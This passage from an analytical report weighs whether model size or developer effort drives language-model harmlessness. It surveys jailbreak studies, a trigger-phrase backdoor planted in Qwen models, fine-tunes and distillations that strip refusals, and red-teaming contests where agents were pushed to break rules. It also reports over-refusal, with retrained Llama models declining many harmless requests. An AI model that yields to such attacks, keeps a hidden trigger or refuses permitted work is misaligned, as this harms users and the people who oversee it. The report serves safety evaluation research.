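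The figure for false answers is due in large part to the larger models' lower starting error rates. Before the extra training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model chose the false answer 53 per cent of the time and the largest 12 per cent, so the largest was already close to the 10 per cent target. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way, and the data no longer ruled out an exponent of 1. The results for risky dispositions are better evidence for an interaction, because all sizes started at between 37 and 48 per cent and the exponent barely changed under the same check.

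Even that advantage seems to fade as models grow. For models with 7 billion parameters or more, the exponent for dispositions was 0.59, and a curved fit put it near 1 at 72 billion, though the interval ran from 0.63 to 1.33. Canale repeated the experiment with five Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found an exponent of 0.30. Excluding the smallest model, which never reached the target because it lost general ability during training, raised the exponent to 0.85, with an interval that included 1. Most of the benefit of size may therefore come from a model being large enough for the recipe, rather than from a steady gain that continues to the largest models.

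There is a mathematical reason to expect small experiments to underestimate how quickly the effort needed to correct failures grows with model size. Suppose correcting one kind of failure takes *N*<sup>0.3</sup> units of effort and correcting another takes 0.01*N*<sup>1.2</sup>, where *N* is model size. The first kind accounts for most of the total in small models, so the exponent looks low, but the second accounts for most of it as *N* grows. Canale proves that for any sum of this form with different exponents, a line fitted to small models underestimates the slope for larger ones. Real effort need not follow this form, but the rising exponents in his data are consistent with it.

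The Pythia estimate has another problem. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest in the reanalysis only 5, and they strengthened the training attacks over those rounds. Small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which probably made them appear to need more compute to train. The four smallest sizes shared one recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

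What a model was trained against could matter more than its size. None of the Pythia classifiers trained only against a weak attack reached the 10 per cent target against the strong one. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour, set off by a trigger phrase, in five Qwen2.5 assistants. At every size, 128 to 256 safety examples that included the trigger removed the behaviour. After 4,096 examples without the trigger, the behaviour remained in four of the five models, including the two largest.

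### How much identically trained models differ

All these comparisons assume that a difference between two models comes from something the researcher changed, but it can also come from chance. A random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training text, so two runs with different seeds produce different models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the seed affects harmlessness, having fixed their predictions in advance.

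The experiment started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of pre-training text. Each base model went through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models of equal size. Each model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and a classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

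The average rate at which a model failed to refuse typically differed by 3.44 percentage points from the long-run average for models pre-trained on the same text. Both models in a comparison have this error, so the standard error of their difference is √(3.44² + 3.44²), or about 4.9 points. Two models trained on the same text with the same recipe could easily differ by up to about 9.5 points by chance. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections of text using one model trained on each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4 per cent of the time, judged by the average of all six models per collection.

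This range sets a rough minimum difference for any claim about size or developer based on one model of each kind. *aiXamine* reported that Gemma 3's resistance to attack fell by about 5 points between 1 and 27 billion parameters, which is well within the range of chance. The 45-point rise in Qwen3.5 is far outside it. Comparing three separately pre-trained models of each kind would reduce the range to about 5.5 points, but companies usually release only one model of each size.

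The 9.5-point figure won't be exactly the same on other tests. The classifier missed many refusals, so it put the average rate of non-refusal at 53 per cent, while a check against human labels suggested about 28 per cent. Rates close to zero also vary less by chance. The rates count every response that wasn't a refusal, whether or not it contained harmful content.

The choice of pre-training text alone could produce a gap between two developers' models. Every model had the same safety training, so none of the variation in their average rates comes from differences in safety effort. Pre-training text accounted for 49 per cent of that variation, the individual pre-training run for 32 per cent, and the order of the safety examples for 19 per cent. The intervals are wide (12 to 70 per cent for the text).

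Chance had an even larger influence on which prompts succeeded. Two models that shared a pre-training run had nearly the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same text, hardly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text. Of 91 types of attack, the most effective was the same for both models in only 27 per cent of pairs from different runs. An evaluator who compares a small and a large model using a single attack may therefore be measuring a quirk of one training run. Averaging over many attacks reduces that risk.

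Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but it may not hold for much larger ones. Testing this by repeating their 75 training runs with 7-billion-parameter models would take more than a million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, since each run at that size took about 15,000 in a project they cite. Kimi K2.5, one of the large open models that Failure-First tested, has about 150 times as many parameters as a model of that size.

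## Experiments that change the safety training and keep the model fixed

If researchers give one copy of a model further safety training and leave another copy alone, the two have the same size, design and pre-training text. Any difference in harmlessness beyond chance must come from the added training. Howe and colleagues did the reverse with the Pythia models, fixing the training recipe and varying the size. Experiments that hold the model fixed show how much safety training can achieve, but not how much of it developers do.

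### Adding safety training to finished models

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center to test what a further round of post-training could add to four open models. Meta had already post-trained the two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters), and Alibaba had done the same for the two Qwen2.5 models (7 and 72 billion).

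The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on questions that each come with a chosen answer and a discarded one. Training makes the chosen answer more likely and the discarded one less likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually needs a separate scoring model, but DPO doesn't, which makes it simpler and cheaper. For each example, training tries to minimise this quantity:

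loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(chosen) / *p*₀(chosen)) − log(*p*(discarded) / *p*₀(discarded))])

Here *p* is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how close the model stays to the original. Before training, *p* equals *p*₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the discarded one.

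Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and combined them with 20 styles of attack to make 61,830 prompts. They trained on some topics and attack styles and tested on others. The discarded answers were each model's own unsafe answers, which numbered between 2,153 and 6,410 depending on the model. To get the chosen answers, the researchers instructed two small models, one from Mistral and one from Microsoft, to answer as harmlessly as possible.

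HPAI-BSC, the centre's AI research group, published these results for the smaller Llama model:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, the researchers' own test prompts | 34.7% | 3.8% |
| Attack success rate, ALERT (a separate set of harmful requests) | 44.6% | 3.8% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Harmless requests refused, hardest part of OR-Bench | 32.4% | 31.9% |
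| Average score on general ability tests | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The attack success rate on the researchers' own prompts fell by 31 percentage points, with almost no change in over-refusal or general ability. The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than three times the 9.5-point range in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Across the four models, the extra training reduced attack success rates by roughly 10 to 30 points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which improved steadily as the researchers added data.

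Some of the improvement may be specific to Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier from Meta that marked the test answers, because the researchers had also used it to pick out safe answers for training. A model trained this way could learn which answers Llama Guard passes, as well as which are harmless. The researchers reviewed the chosen answers themselves, which reduces the risk. They also compared Llama Guard with five human raters on 1,000 answers. When the raters were sure, it agreed with them only 78 per cent of the time, though that is about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

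### Model family and the response to training

Before the extra training, the larger models were significantly safer than the smaller ones on the two hardest tests, which matches the size pattern Pal found in the same two families. The pattern no longer held after training on 1,000 examples, when the Llama model with 8 billion parameters was safer than the Qwen model with 72 billion. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues concluded that a model's family affected its response to safety training more than its size did.

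The comparison between those two models is imperfect because the researchers used different training settings for small and large models. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was ten times higher for the large models, and each update used eight times as many examples. However, the two small models shared settings, and Llama still improved faster than Qwen.

The researchers found no cause in the developers' technical reports. Both companies had pre-trained their models on more than 15 trillion tokens and had used DPO themselves. Something in Meta's earlier training may have made refusals easier to strengthen. Llama Guard may also judge Llama's answers more favourably, since Meta made both. Two families are too few to tell how common such differences are.

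If the family difference is real, it complicates measuring safety effort by what a developer spends. Two organisations could run the same training on models of similar size and get different results because one started from Llama and the other from Qwen. Part of the developer effect would then be due to whoever built the original model.

The Llama models also learned to refuse too much. The 70-billion-parameter model became the safest of the four, but after nearly 4,000 examples it refused more than 20 per cent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. In a further test, the smaller Llama model refused up to 35 per cent of these requests after 50,000 examples, and up to 70 per cent of the hardest ones. The large Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even after 100,000 examples. These figures are approximate because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot",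 which can also appear in a helpful answer.

### Fine-tunes with and without refusals

Further training can also make a model more harmful. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that most of the fine-tunes in their study were more harmful than the models they came from. These included the Hermes models from Nous Research and two other groups, Dolphin and OpenHermes, whose makers trained them on data without refusals or moral objections.

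The AI search company Perplexity had also fine-tuned Llama models, but its versions behaved much like Meta's originals, so training by a second organisation doesn't necessarily weaken refusals. The difference most likely comes from what each organisation wanted its model to do. Nous Research, for instance, believes that building refusals into a model cuts off useful lines of thought.

Even the models trained without refusals often added warnings or offered harmless alternatives. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that some of the original safety training survived, or that the makers missed some cautious examples when they filtered their data.

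### How distillation changes refusals

The makers of Dolphin and OpenHermes removed refusals on purpose, but a developer can also weaken refusals while trying to improve something else. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations to improve reasoning, and Li and colleagues found the distilled models generally less safe than the models they came from.

In the most striking case, the attack success rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose after distillation from 7.9 to 58.6 per cent on one collection of harmful requests under one type of attack. Li and colleagues say the starting model had already been through Meta's post-training. If so, the distillation undid much of Meta's protection despite the model's size.

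Li and colleagues also report exceptions. On another collection of requests, a stronger version of the same attack succeeded 16.1 per cent of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 9.0 per cent of the time against DeepSeek's distilled version. A different and more effective attack succeeded almost equally often against the two, at 36.5 and 37.3 per cent. The distillations that started from models without post-training may have had few refusals to lose, so a high rate after distillation would mean that DeepSeek added too little safety training rather than that it weakened existing refusals.

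*aiXamine* compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek's distillation of it. Higher scores are better:

| Area | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek's distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to altered text | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Resistance to attack | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 90.3 | 89.2 |

*aiXamine* gives most prominence to the fall from 56.9 to 2.6. That score measures how well the model handles classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, after someone has altered the wording to confuse it. It does not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. *aiXamine* attributes the fall to the distilled model's training, in which it learned only by copying R1's text and never received corrections on its own answers. According to the paper, this made the model overconfident, so a small change in wording could cause a wrong answer.

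A score of 2.6 is surprisingly low even for an overconfident model. Each task has only two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score between about 33 and 50. The distilled model may often have failed to give a usable answer. *aiXamine* limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and a model that writes out long reasoning could reach that limit before answering.

The 23-point fall in safety alignment is more relevant to harmlessness, though it too may be exaggerated. Two of the nine tests behind that score use the moderation software that marked down Qwen3.5. If the distilled Llama model lost about 60 points on each of these two tests, they would account for 13 of the 23 points. Even a drop from 100 to 0 on both would lower the average by only 22 points, so the model must also have done worse on at least some of the other tests, which mostly measure refusals.

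*aiXamine* also includes a version of the same Llama model from Deep Cogito, which used a different distillation method. This version was only moderately less robust to altered text than the original, and Deep Cogito's version of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters was more robust than the original. The distillation method therefore matters a great deal for robustness to altered text, but these results don't show whether the same is true for refusals.

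Post-training can also improve a model's resistance to attack without changing its size. Alibaba released a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters in April 2025 and an updated reasoning version of the same size in July. Li and colleagues tested both with the two attacks they had used to compare the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The attack success rate fell from 16.8 to 2.0 per cent under one attack and from 35.0 to 15.2 per cent under the other. Li and colleagues suggest that Alibaba had begun to put more emphasis on safety. But the July model was built only for reasoning, whereas the April one could switch reasoning on and off, so the improvement may have other causes. Alibaba was already a rich company in April, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the earlier model's weakness.

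### What basic refusal training costs

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' largest training runs took the equivalent of 1.6 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for a small model and 10.2 hours for a large one. They estimate that these runs would cost about $3 and $20 at cloud prices, which almost any organisation that can afford to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model could also afford. They put the computing cost of pre-training a language model at tens of millions of dollars.

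These prices cover only the final training run. The whole project involved 270 training runs and 1,048 safety evaluations, and the evaluations used about twice as much energy as the training. The researchers also sorted nearly 3,000 requests by topic, reviewed the safe answers and had three people rate each of the 1,000 answers used to check Llama Guard. At one minute per rating, that check alone would take 50 hours, so the staff time cost far more than the computing.

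The researchers released their data and trained models, so another organisation wouldn't have to repeat all of this work. It would still have to collect its own model's unsafe answers and check the result, but a small team could do that.

If a developer's model answers many of the harmful requests in a standard test, a lack of money is probably not the main reason. The developer may not want the model to refuse, may not have made refusals a priority, or may worry about annoying users by refusing too often. It may also lack people with the right experience, a shortage of resources that the price of computing doesn't include.

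The Barcelona experiment strongly supports the claim that safety training makes models more harmless. But the low cost of this training counts against the claim that richer developers make more harmless models because they can afford more of it, at least for the basic refusals that most benchmarks measure. Wealthy developers' models may still be more harmless on average, possibly because large companies have more to lose from a scandal and so choose to do more safety training.

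The $3 figure doesn't include the earlier training by Meta and Alibaba, which had already taught all four models to follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. It therefore applies only to organisations that build on someone else's finished model. A developer that starts with a model straight from pre-training has to do much more. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that leading open models now go through post-training with preference datasets that often contain millions of examples, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that work is necessary for basic refusals.

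### Resistance to skilled attackers

Someone who believes that money matters could accept all of this and reply that getting a model to refuse plain requests is easy, but stopping a skilled, persistent attacker may take far more work. This is because the developer has to find weaknesses before attackers do, fix them without making the model useless, and then look for any that remain.

Scores in *aiXamine* support the first step of this argument, that a model can reliably refuse plain harmful requests and still be vulnerable to attack. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 99.0 for safety alignment but only 56.8 for resistance to attack. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is similar in size, scored 97.5 for safety alignment and 87.7 for resistance to attack. It was worse than Phi-4 at answering harmless requests, scoring 74.5 against 86.3, so some of its resistance may come from general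 caution. The comparison also doesn't show that resistance depends on a developer's wealth, because Microsoft is wealthy and its model was still weak under attack.

Protection against one attack also carries over poorly to others. In *aiXamine*'s tests of resistance to attack, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points, versus 17 for safety alignment. *aiXamine* compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples but not the general rule behind them. A small safety dataset could have this effect, and a developer that tested only familiar attacks would not notice.

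The Barcelona results are more encouraging, because the retrained models also resisted attack styles that were absent from their training data. The most successful style in the test worked only about 5 per cent of the time. But one of the unseen styles came from the same published method as two of the training styles, so the unseen styles were not entirely different from the training data. The test also used a fixed list of prompts, so it did not measure how well the models resist an attacker who reads a refusal and tries something else.

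Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also found that the most effective attack styles differed from model to model, regardless of family or size. A developer therefore has to test each model separately and can't rely on a list of weaknesses found in another model, or even in a smaller version of its own. A large budget could matter much more for this work than for basic refusal training, since it pays for skilled testers and repeated rounds of repair. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of the resulting safety, and the number of hours that experts need to get past a model's safeguards would be a better one.

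## Closed-source models, whose sizes are not published

Developers of closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish neither the models' parameter counts nor what they spend on safety. Researchers studying whether size or effort makes these models harmless therefore have no direct measurement of either.

Harmlessness is also harder to measure in closed models, because a test through an online service may include the developer's filters, which the developer could quickly tighten to improve the score. *aiXamine* left the filters on to measure what users encounter. Its scores for closed models are therefore useful to a buyer, but they don't separate the models' own refusals from the effect of the filters.

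A service may run a different model from the one a researcher expects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a check of 31 services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers whose statistical pattern didn't match that of Meta's original. Outsiders can't run the same check on a closed model, because they have no original to compare it with.

### Stand-ins for size

Researchers often use price and speed as substitutes for parameter count. A larger model needs more computing for each answer, so it tends to be slower and cost more. But the cost also depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests a company processes together, and Li puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two or more. Companies can also charge more or less than a model costs to run. If a developer checks every request with a separate monitoring model, the price may include that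 too, and a correlation between price and harmlessness would then partly reflect the safeguards rather than model size.

Price is an especially poor guide to total size for models such as Kimi K2, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Running costs depend mainly on the parameters in use, which for Kimi K2 are about a thirtieth of the total. Li found that the total better predicts how much a model knows, but it's unclear which count should matter for harmlessness.

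Capability scores are easy to get, but they depend on a model's age as well as its size. Li cites an estimate that the capability that developers can fit into each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a new model could use about a tenth of the parameters to match the exam scores of one released a year earlier.

Other researchers use outside estimates of training compute, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did in a study of how accurate language models' claims were in political conversations. Among open models that AISI had given identical chat training, the larger ones made more accurate claims. But accuracy varied widely among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, and some leading models were only about as accurate as much smaller ones. This shows how differences in post-training can hide an effect of scale, though the study didn't measure harmlessness.

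The last stand-in for size is the product name. Anthropic sells a small model called Haiku, OpenAI adds "mini" to the names of some smaller models, and Google has its Flash line. These names probably rank one developer's models from the same generation correctly by size. They don't show whether the large model is twice or twenty times the size of the small one, or whether Anthropic's small model is bigger than Google's. A developer can also make a new model larger than its predecessor and keep the name.

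### Estimating size from what a model knows

Li's own method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A developer can improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, but a model can't work out the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning, so it has to store it. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that knows more obscure facts should therefore have more parameters.

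Li compiled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, and the fit accounted for 91 per cent of the variation. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li finds its score on this line and reads off the matching number of parameters.

To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72 per cent of models and within a factor of three for 86 per cent. The 90 per cent interval for a closed model runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it, so for a model that Li estimates at 1 trillion parameters, the interval is about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Li gives estimates for 97 closed models.

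Even these wide ranges may be too narrow. The paper originally estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, examined these figures. Correcting the questions and the scoring lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from roughly 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. In an online reply, Li showed that the estimate could be 2.6 or 7.8 trillion depending on how the scoring treated wrong answers, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The current version of the paper uses simpler scoring and reports ranges.

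Errors this large would make a real effect of size look smaller. If the errors are random, a regression on estimated sizes gives:

expected slope = true slope × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance of the true log sizes and *E* is the variance of the errors. If the 90 per cent interval extends a factor of three either way, *E* is about 0.084 on the log10 scale. If nearly all the closed models in a sample are within a tenfold range of sizes, *V* is about 0.063. The fraction is then 0.063 / 0.147, or about 0.43, so the regression would underestimate the effect by more than half. With the wider interval from the corrected scoring, it would underestimate the effect by about three-quarters.

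The errors probably depend on how cautious a model is, though. A cautious model may decline to answer a factual question even if it has stored the answer, and Li warns that a strict refusal policy can hide a large part of the facts a model has stored. The method then underestimates the model's size. If the most harmless closed models also decline most often, they will look smaller than they are, which could hide or even reverse a trend towards safer large models. Testing more models would not fix this, because the error would still be related to harmlessness.

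### Capability and resistance to attack

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI judged that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them. The report draws on two years of testing more than 30 leading systems. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attack and found what it called a minimal correlation. The R² was 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for just under 10 per cent of the variation in resistance.

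The square root of 0.097 is about 0.31, so the correlation is at least as strong as the −0.27 that the Delft team read as a size trend. The signs differ only because AISI measured resistance and the Delft team measured harmful answers. The larger or more capable models did slightly better in both studies, but AISI treated the relationship as close to nothing.

The data come from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search medical records or buy goods. The participants didn't know which of 22 models they were attacking. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

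The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. They measured each model's resistance by the average success rate of attacks that had originally worked on other models, and compared this with its capability. This is fairer than using the raw competition results, which depend on how much time skilled participants spent on each model. OpenAI's o3, for instance, was added late, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

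If AISI's chart covers the same 19 models, the 95 per cent interval around the correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. A study would need about 80 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.31, so AISI was right to say only that it had not yet seen strong evidence of a trend. This result doesn't show that capability is unimportant, and it is even weaker evidence about size, which AISI did not measure.

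Part of the correlation could also come from effort, if companies usually put their most advanced safeguards on their most capable systems.

The competition's tasks fell into four groups: revealing private information, adopting goals that conflict with the agent's instructions, producing prohibited content, and taking prohibited actions. Only producing prohibited content closely resembles answering a harmful request, so most of the competition didn't test harmlessness in the usual sense. In one task, participants tried to make a sales agent charge ten times the legal limit for insulin, and a model that did so could still refuse every request for malware.

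The number of attempts also affects whether a comparison can show any difference between models. With one attempt per task, the 19 models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of tasks. With ten attempts, most broke them on close to 100 per cent. After 100 attempts, a comparison of large and small models would show almost no difference, because nearly all of them would have failed nearly every task.

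*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also contains some evidence of a developer effect. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant to attack in the competition. Attacks that worked on one model also tended to work on others from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models from one company have similar strengths and weaknesses, probably because they share training data and methods.

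### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's report compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for an attack that would get each system to answer a wide range of requests related to biological weapons. The first system took them 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new attack.

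The difference is visible only because AISI measured expert time. Both systems eventually failed, and the final attacks worked about equally well on both, so a pass-or-fail test would have given them the same result. But a comparison of two systems can't establish what caused the difference. AISI doesn't name them, give their sizes, or report whether the same company made both. Luck matters too, since another expert might have taken two hours or twenty to find the second weakness.

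AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the same result as a sign that attacks are taking longer to find for some models and kinds of request. This may be right, because AISI also describes several companies adding new layers of protection over the period. But if the two systems came from different developers, some of the gap probably existed already and isn't progress.

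Another AISI comparison separates effort from size more cleanly because it involves a single model. The experts needed much less time to get answers to other harmful requests than to requests about biological misuse, and size can't explain that difference. AISI attributes it to companies building some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one category of request. It adds that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a developer can block those requests without annoying many customers. Part of the difference may therefore come from the subject matter rather than developer effort.

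Systems within the same category also differ in how well they resist attacks. In AISI's latest tests, basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to break others. AISI says that effort, resources and company decisions usually explain these differences. It works with leading developers to test and improve their safeguards, so its staff probably know far more about each company's defences than they can publish.

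Outsiders can't check this judgement, because the report contains no figures for the staff, money or hours any company spent. The reasoning may also be circular. If experts conclude that a company worked hard on its safeguards because those safeguards were hard to break, effort will always appear to explain why safeguards are strong. To test the claim, AISI would need to measure effort before the attacks began.

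AISI sometimes tested systems before release or with different safeguards from the public version, so its results don't always apply to the product customers use. The results also cover only models released up to October 2025.

### Large and small models from the same closed developer

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, which it describes as roughly ten times larger, though OpenAI has published neither size. It concludes that the models' resistance to attack did not differ in proportion to their size. But GPT-4.5's larger size could still have made it modestly more resistant, even if the improvement was far less than tenfold.

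The study also compares two of OpenAI's small models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which are about equally capable but differed substantially in resistance. Something other than capability, such as their safety training, must have changed between them.

*aiXamine* includes several pairs of models that a developer sold under the same tier name in successive versions. Higher scores are better.

| Tier | Versions | Resistance to attack | Harmless requests answered |
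|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku | 3.5, then 4.5 | 70.5, then 98.5 | 67.2, then 82.3 |
| Google's Gemini Flash | 2.5, then 3 | 49.7, then 70.3 | 90.4, then 94.4 |
| xAI's Grok Fast | 4, then 4.1 | 73.2, then 78.1 | 88.3, then 88.2 |

Resistance rose in all three tiers, and no developer's models became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. Haiku improved by 28 points on the first measure and 15 on the second. Better training or better filters could explain these gains even if the models didn't grow. Newer models weren't always more resistant, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored 50.3 for resistance, slightly higher than its successor.

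The pairs show that a small tier can become much more resistant within one version, but Anthropic may also have made Haiku larger. Li's method couldn't rule this out. Its margin of error is a factor of three either way, so a model that had doubled in size could easily get the same estimate as before.

### When high scores hide differences

In *aiXamine*'s main table, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Grok 4" is Grok 4 Fast and "Gemini 3" is Gemini 3 Flash. These are the developers' smaller or faster products, so the results don't show how resistant their flagships are. The short names make the table look like a comparison of leading closed models with much smaller open ones, and anyone who used them to guess at size would put these models in the wrong group.

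The first column of scores in the table below averages the seven tests that mostly measure refusals of harmful requests and excludes the two that depend on moderation software. The adaptive attack is one of the three tests used to calculate the overall resistance score.

| Model | Refusal tests | Resistance to attack, overall | Adaptive attack only | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
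| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 96 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.1 | 90.2 | 75 | 87.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98.7 | 73.2 | 23 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.3 | 70.3 | 20 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 99.7 | 98.8 | at least 96 | 78.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast score less than a point apart on the refusal tests, where nearly every model is close to the maximum. Under the adaptive attack, they score 96, 75 and 23 respectively. The refusal tests alone would therefore make the three developers' safeguards look equally good.

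All 20 models in *aiXamine*'s detailed results for safety alignment passed all 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, one of the refusal tests, so it shows no differences between them. A model with no failures in 100 requests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would matter a lot in a product with millions of users.

The same problem can affect system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Suppose a developer reports that its large model responds harmlessly to 99.8 per cent of harmful requests and its small model to 99.4 per cent. The scores differ by only 0.4 percentage points, but the small model gives three times as many harmful answers. The developer would need to send about 4,000 requests to each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. With a few hundred requests each, the small model could easily score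 higher by chance.

The gaps under attack depend heavily on the adaptive test. Claude Haiku 4.5 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 28 points overall, and the adaptive test accounts for 25 of them. Both models score above 94 on the other two tests. The adaptive scores are nearly all whole percentages, which suggests that the test used only about 100 requests. The 3-point adaptive difference between Grok and Gemini could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 76-point difference between Claude and Gemini is far too large to be explained that way.

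General caution explains part of the pattern. Among the five models, the more resistant a model was, the fewer harmless requests it answered. Multiplying the two scores, as *SAGE* did with its own measures, gives 81 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 79 for GPT-5 mini, 78 for Qwen3.5-9B, 66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 65 for Grok 4 Fast. The gaps are smaller, but the models still fall into two groups. Greater resistance doesn't require more caution, since the newer Haiku resisted more and answered more harmless requests than the older one.

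The result for Qwen3.5-9B is the hardest to reconcile with a strong form of the size explanation. The model has only 9 billion parameters, and *aiXamine* ran it on local machines, without a company's filters. It was still about as resistant as Claude Haiku 4.5 running with whatever filters Anthropic's service uses. A model can therefore score near the maximum on these tests without being very large or having a filter, though Qwen3.5-9B does so partly by refusing many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

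The scores also give little support to the idea that a developer's wealth determines how harmless its models are. Google is much richer than Anthropic, but Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest resistance of the five models. Google may have chosen to make its model refuse less, since it also answered more of the harmless requests than the other four did, or it may have saved its strongest safeguards for other products.

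## Measuring what developers put into safety

Knowing how much work each company had done on refusals and filters would help explain why Google's model was less resistant than Anthropic's. Almost no study of harmlessness measures that work. Most compare the models' scores and infer the work from them.

Li and colleagues interpret the differences between model families in their ranking as signs of "varying institutional investments in safety research", but their only evidence of investment is the scores themselves. If a high score is taken as proof that a developer invested heavily, investment will appear to explain high scores in any dataset, including one where the real cause was the pre-training text or luck. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that safety efforts are "not directly comparable" between models.

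Li and colleagues work at Huawei, and they were surprised to find that the company's 7-billion-parameter openPangu model was less safe than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had released more than a year earlier. Their reasoning implies that Huawei invested less in safety than Meta. That may be true, but their paper gives no figures for Huawei's safety staff or spending. *SAGE*, the Microsoft study that attributed its results to developers' priorities, also gives no figures for the work behind Microsoft's own low-scoring Phi-3 models.

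### What would count as independent evidence

An independent measure of effort has to come from something other than the harmlessness score, such as staff records, computing logs or the hours that testers spent on a model before its release. With a figure like this for each model, a researcher could use it in a regression instead of a developer term:

rate = *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × log(hours of safety work)

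*c* should be negative if safety work reduces harmful answers, and close to zero if it makes no difference. A value close to zero would count against the effort explanation, but inferring effort from the scores can never produce one.

Even accurate records of safety work could be misleading, because developers probably spend more time on models that do badly in early tests. The models with the most hours of safety work could then be among the least harmless, even if every hour helped. Researchers would need to know how each model behaved before the work began. The Barcelona experiment avoided this problem because the researchers tested each model before and after training it.

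The available measures are much less direct. Some concern resources or effort, and others concern disclosure (what a developer tells the public) or outcomes (how its models behave).

### Staff, money and computing power

A count of the people who work on safety would measure effort fairly directly. The non-profit Future of Life Institute asked for this number in a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine developers. Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a head count, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas without saying how many people worked in them.

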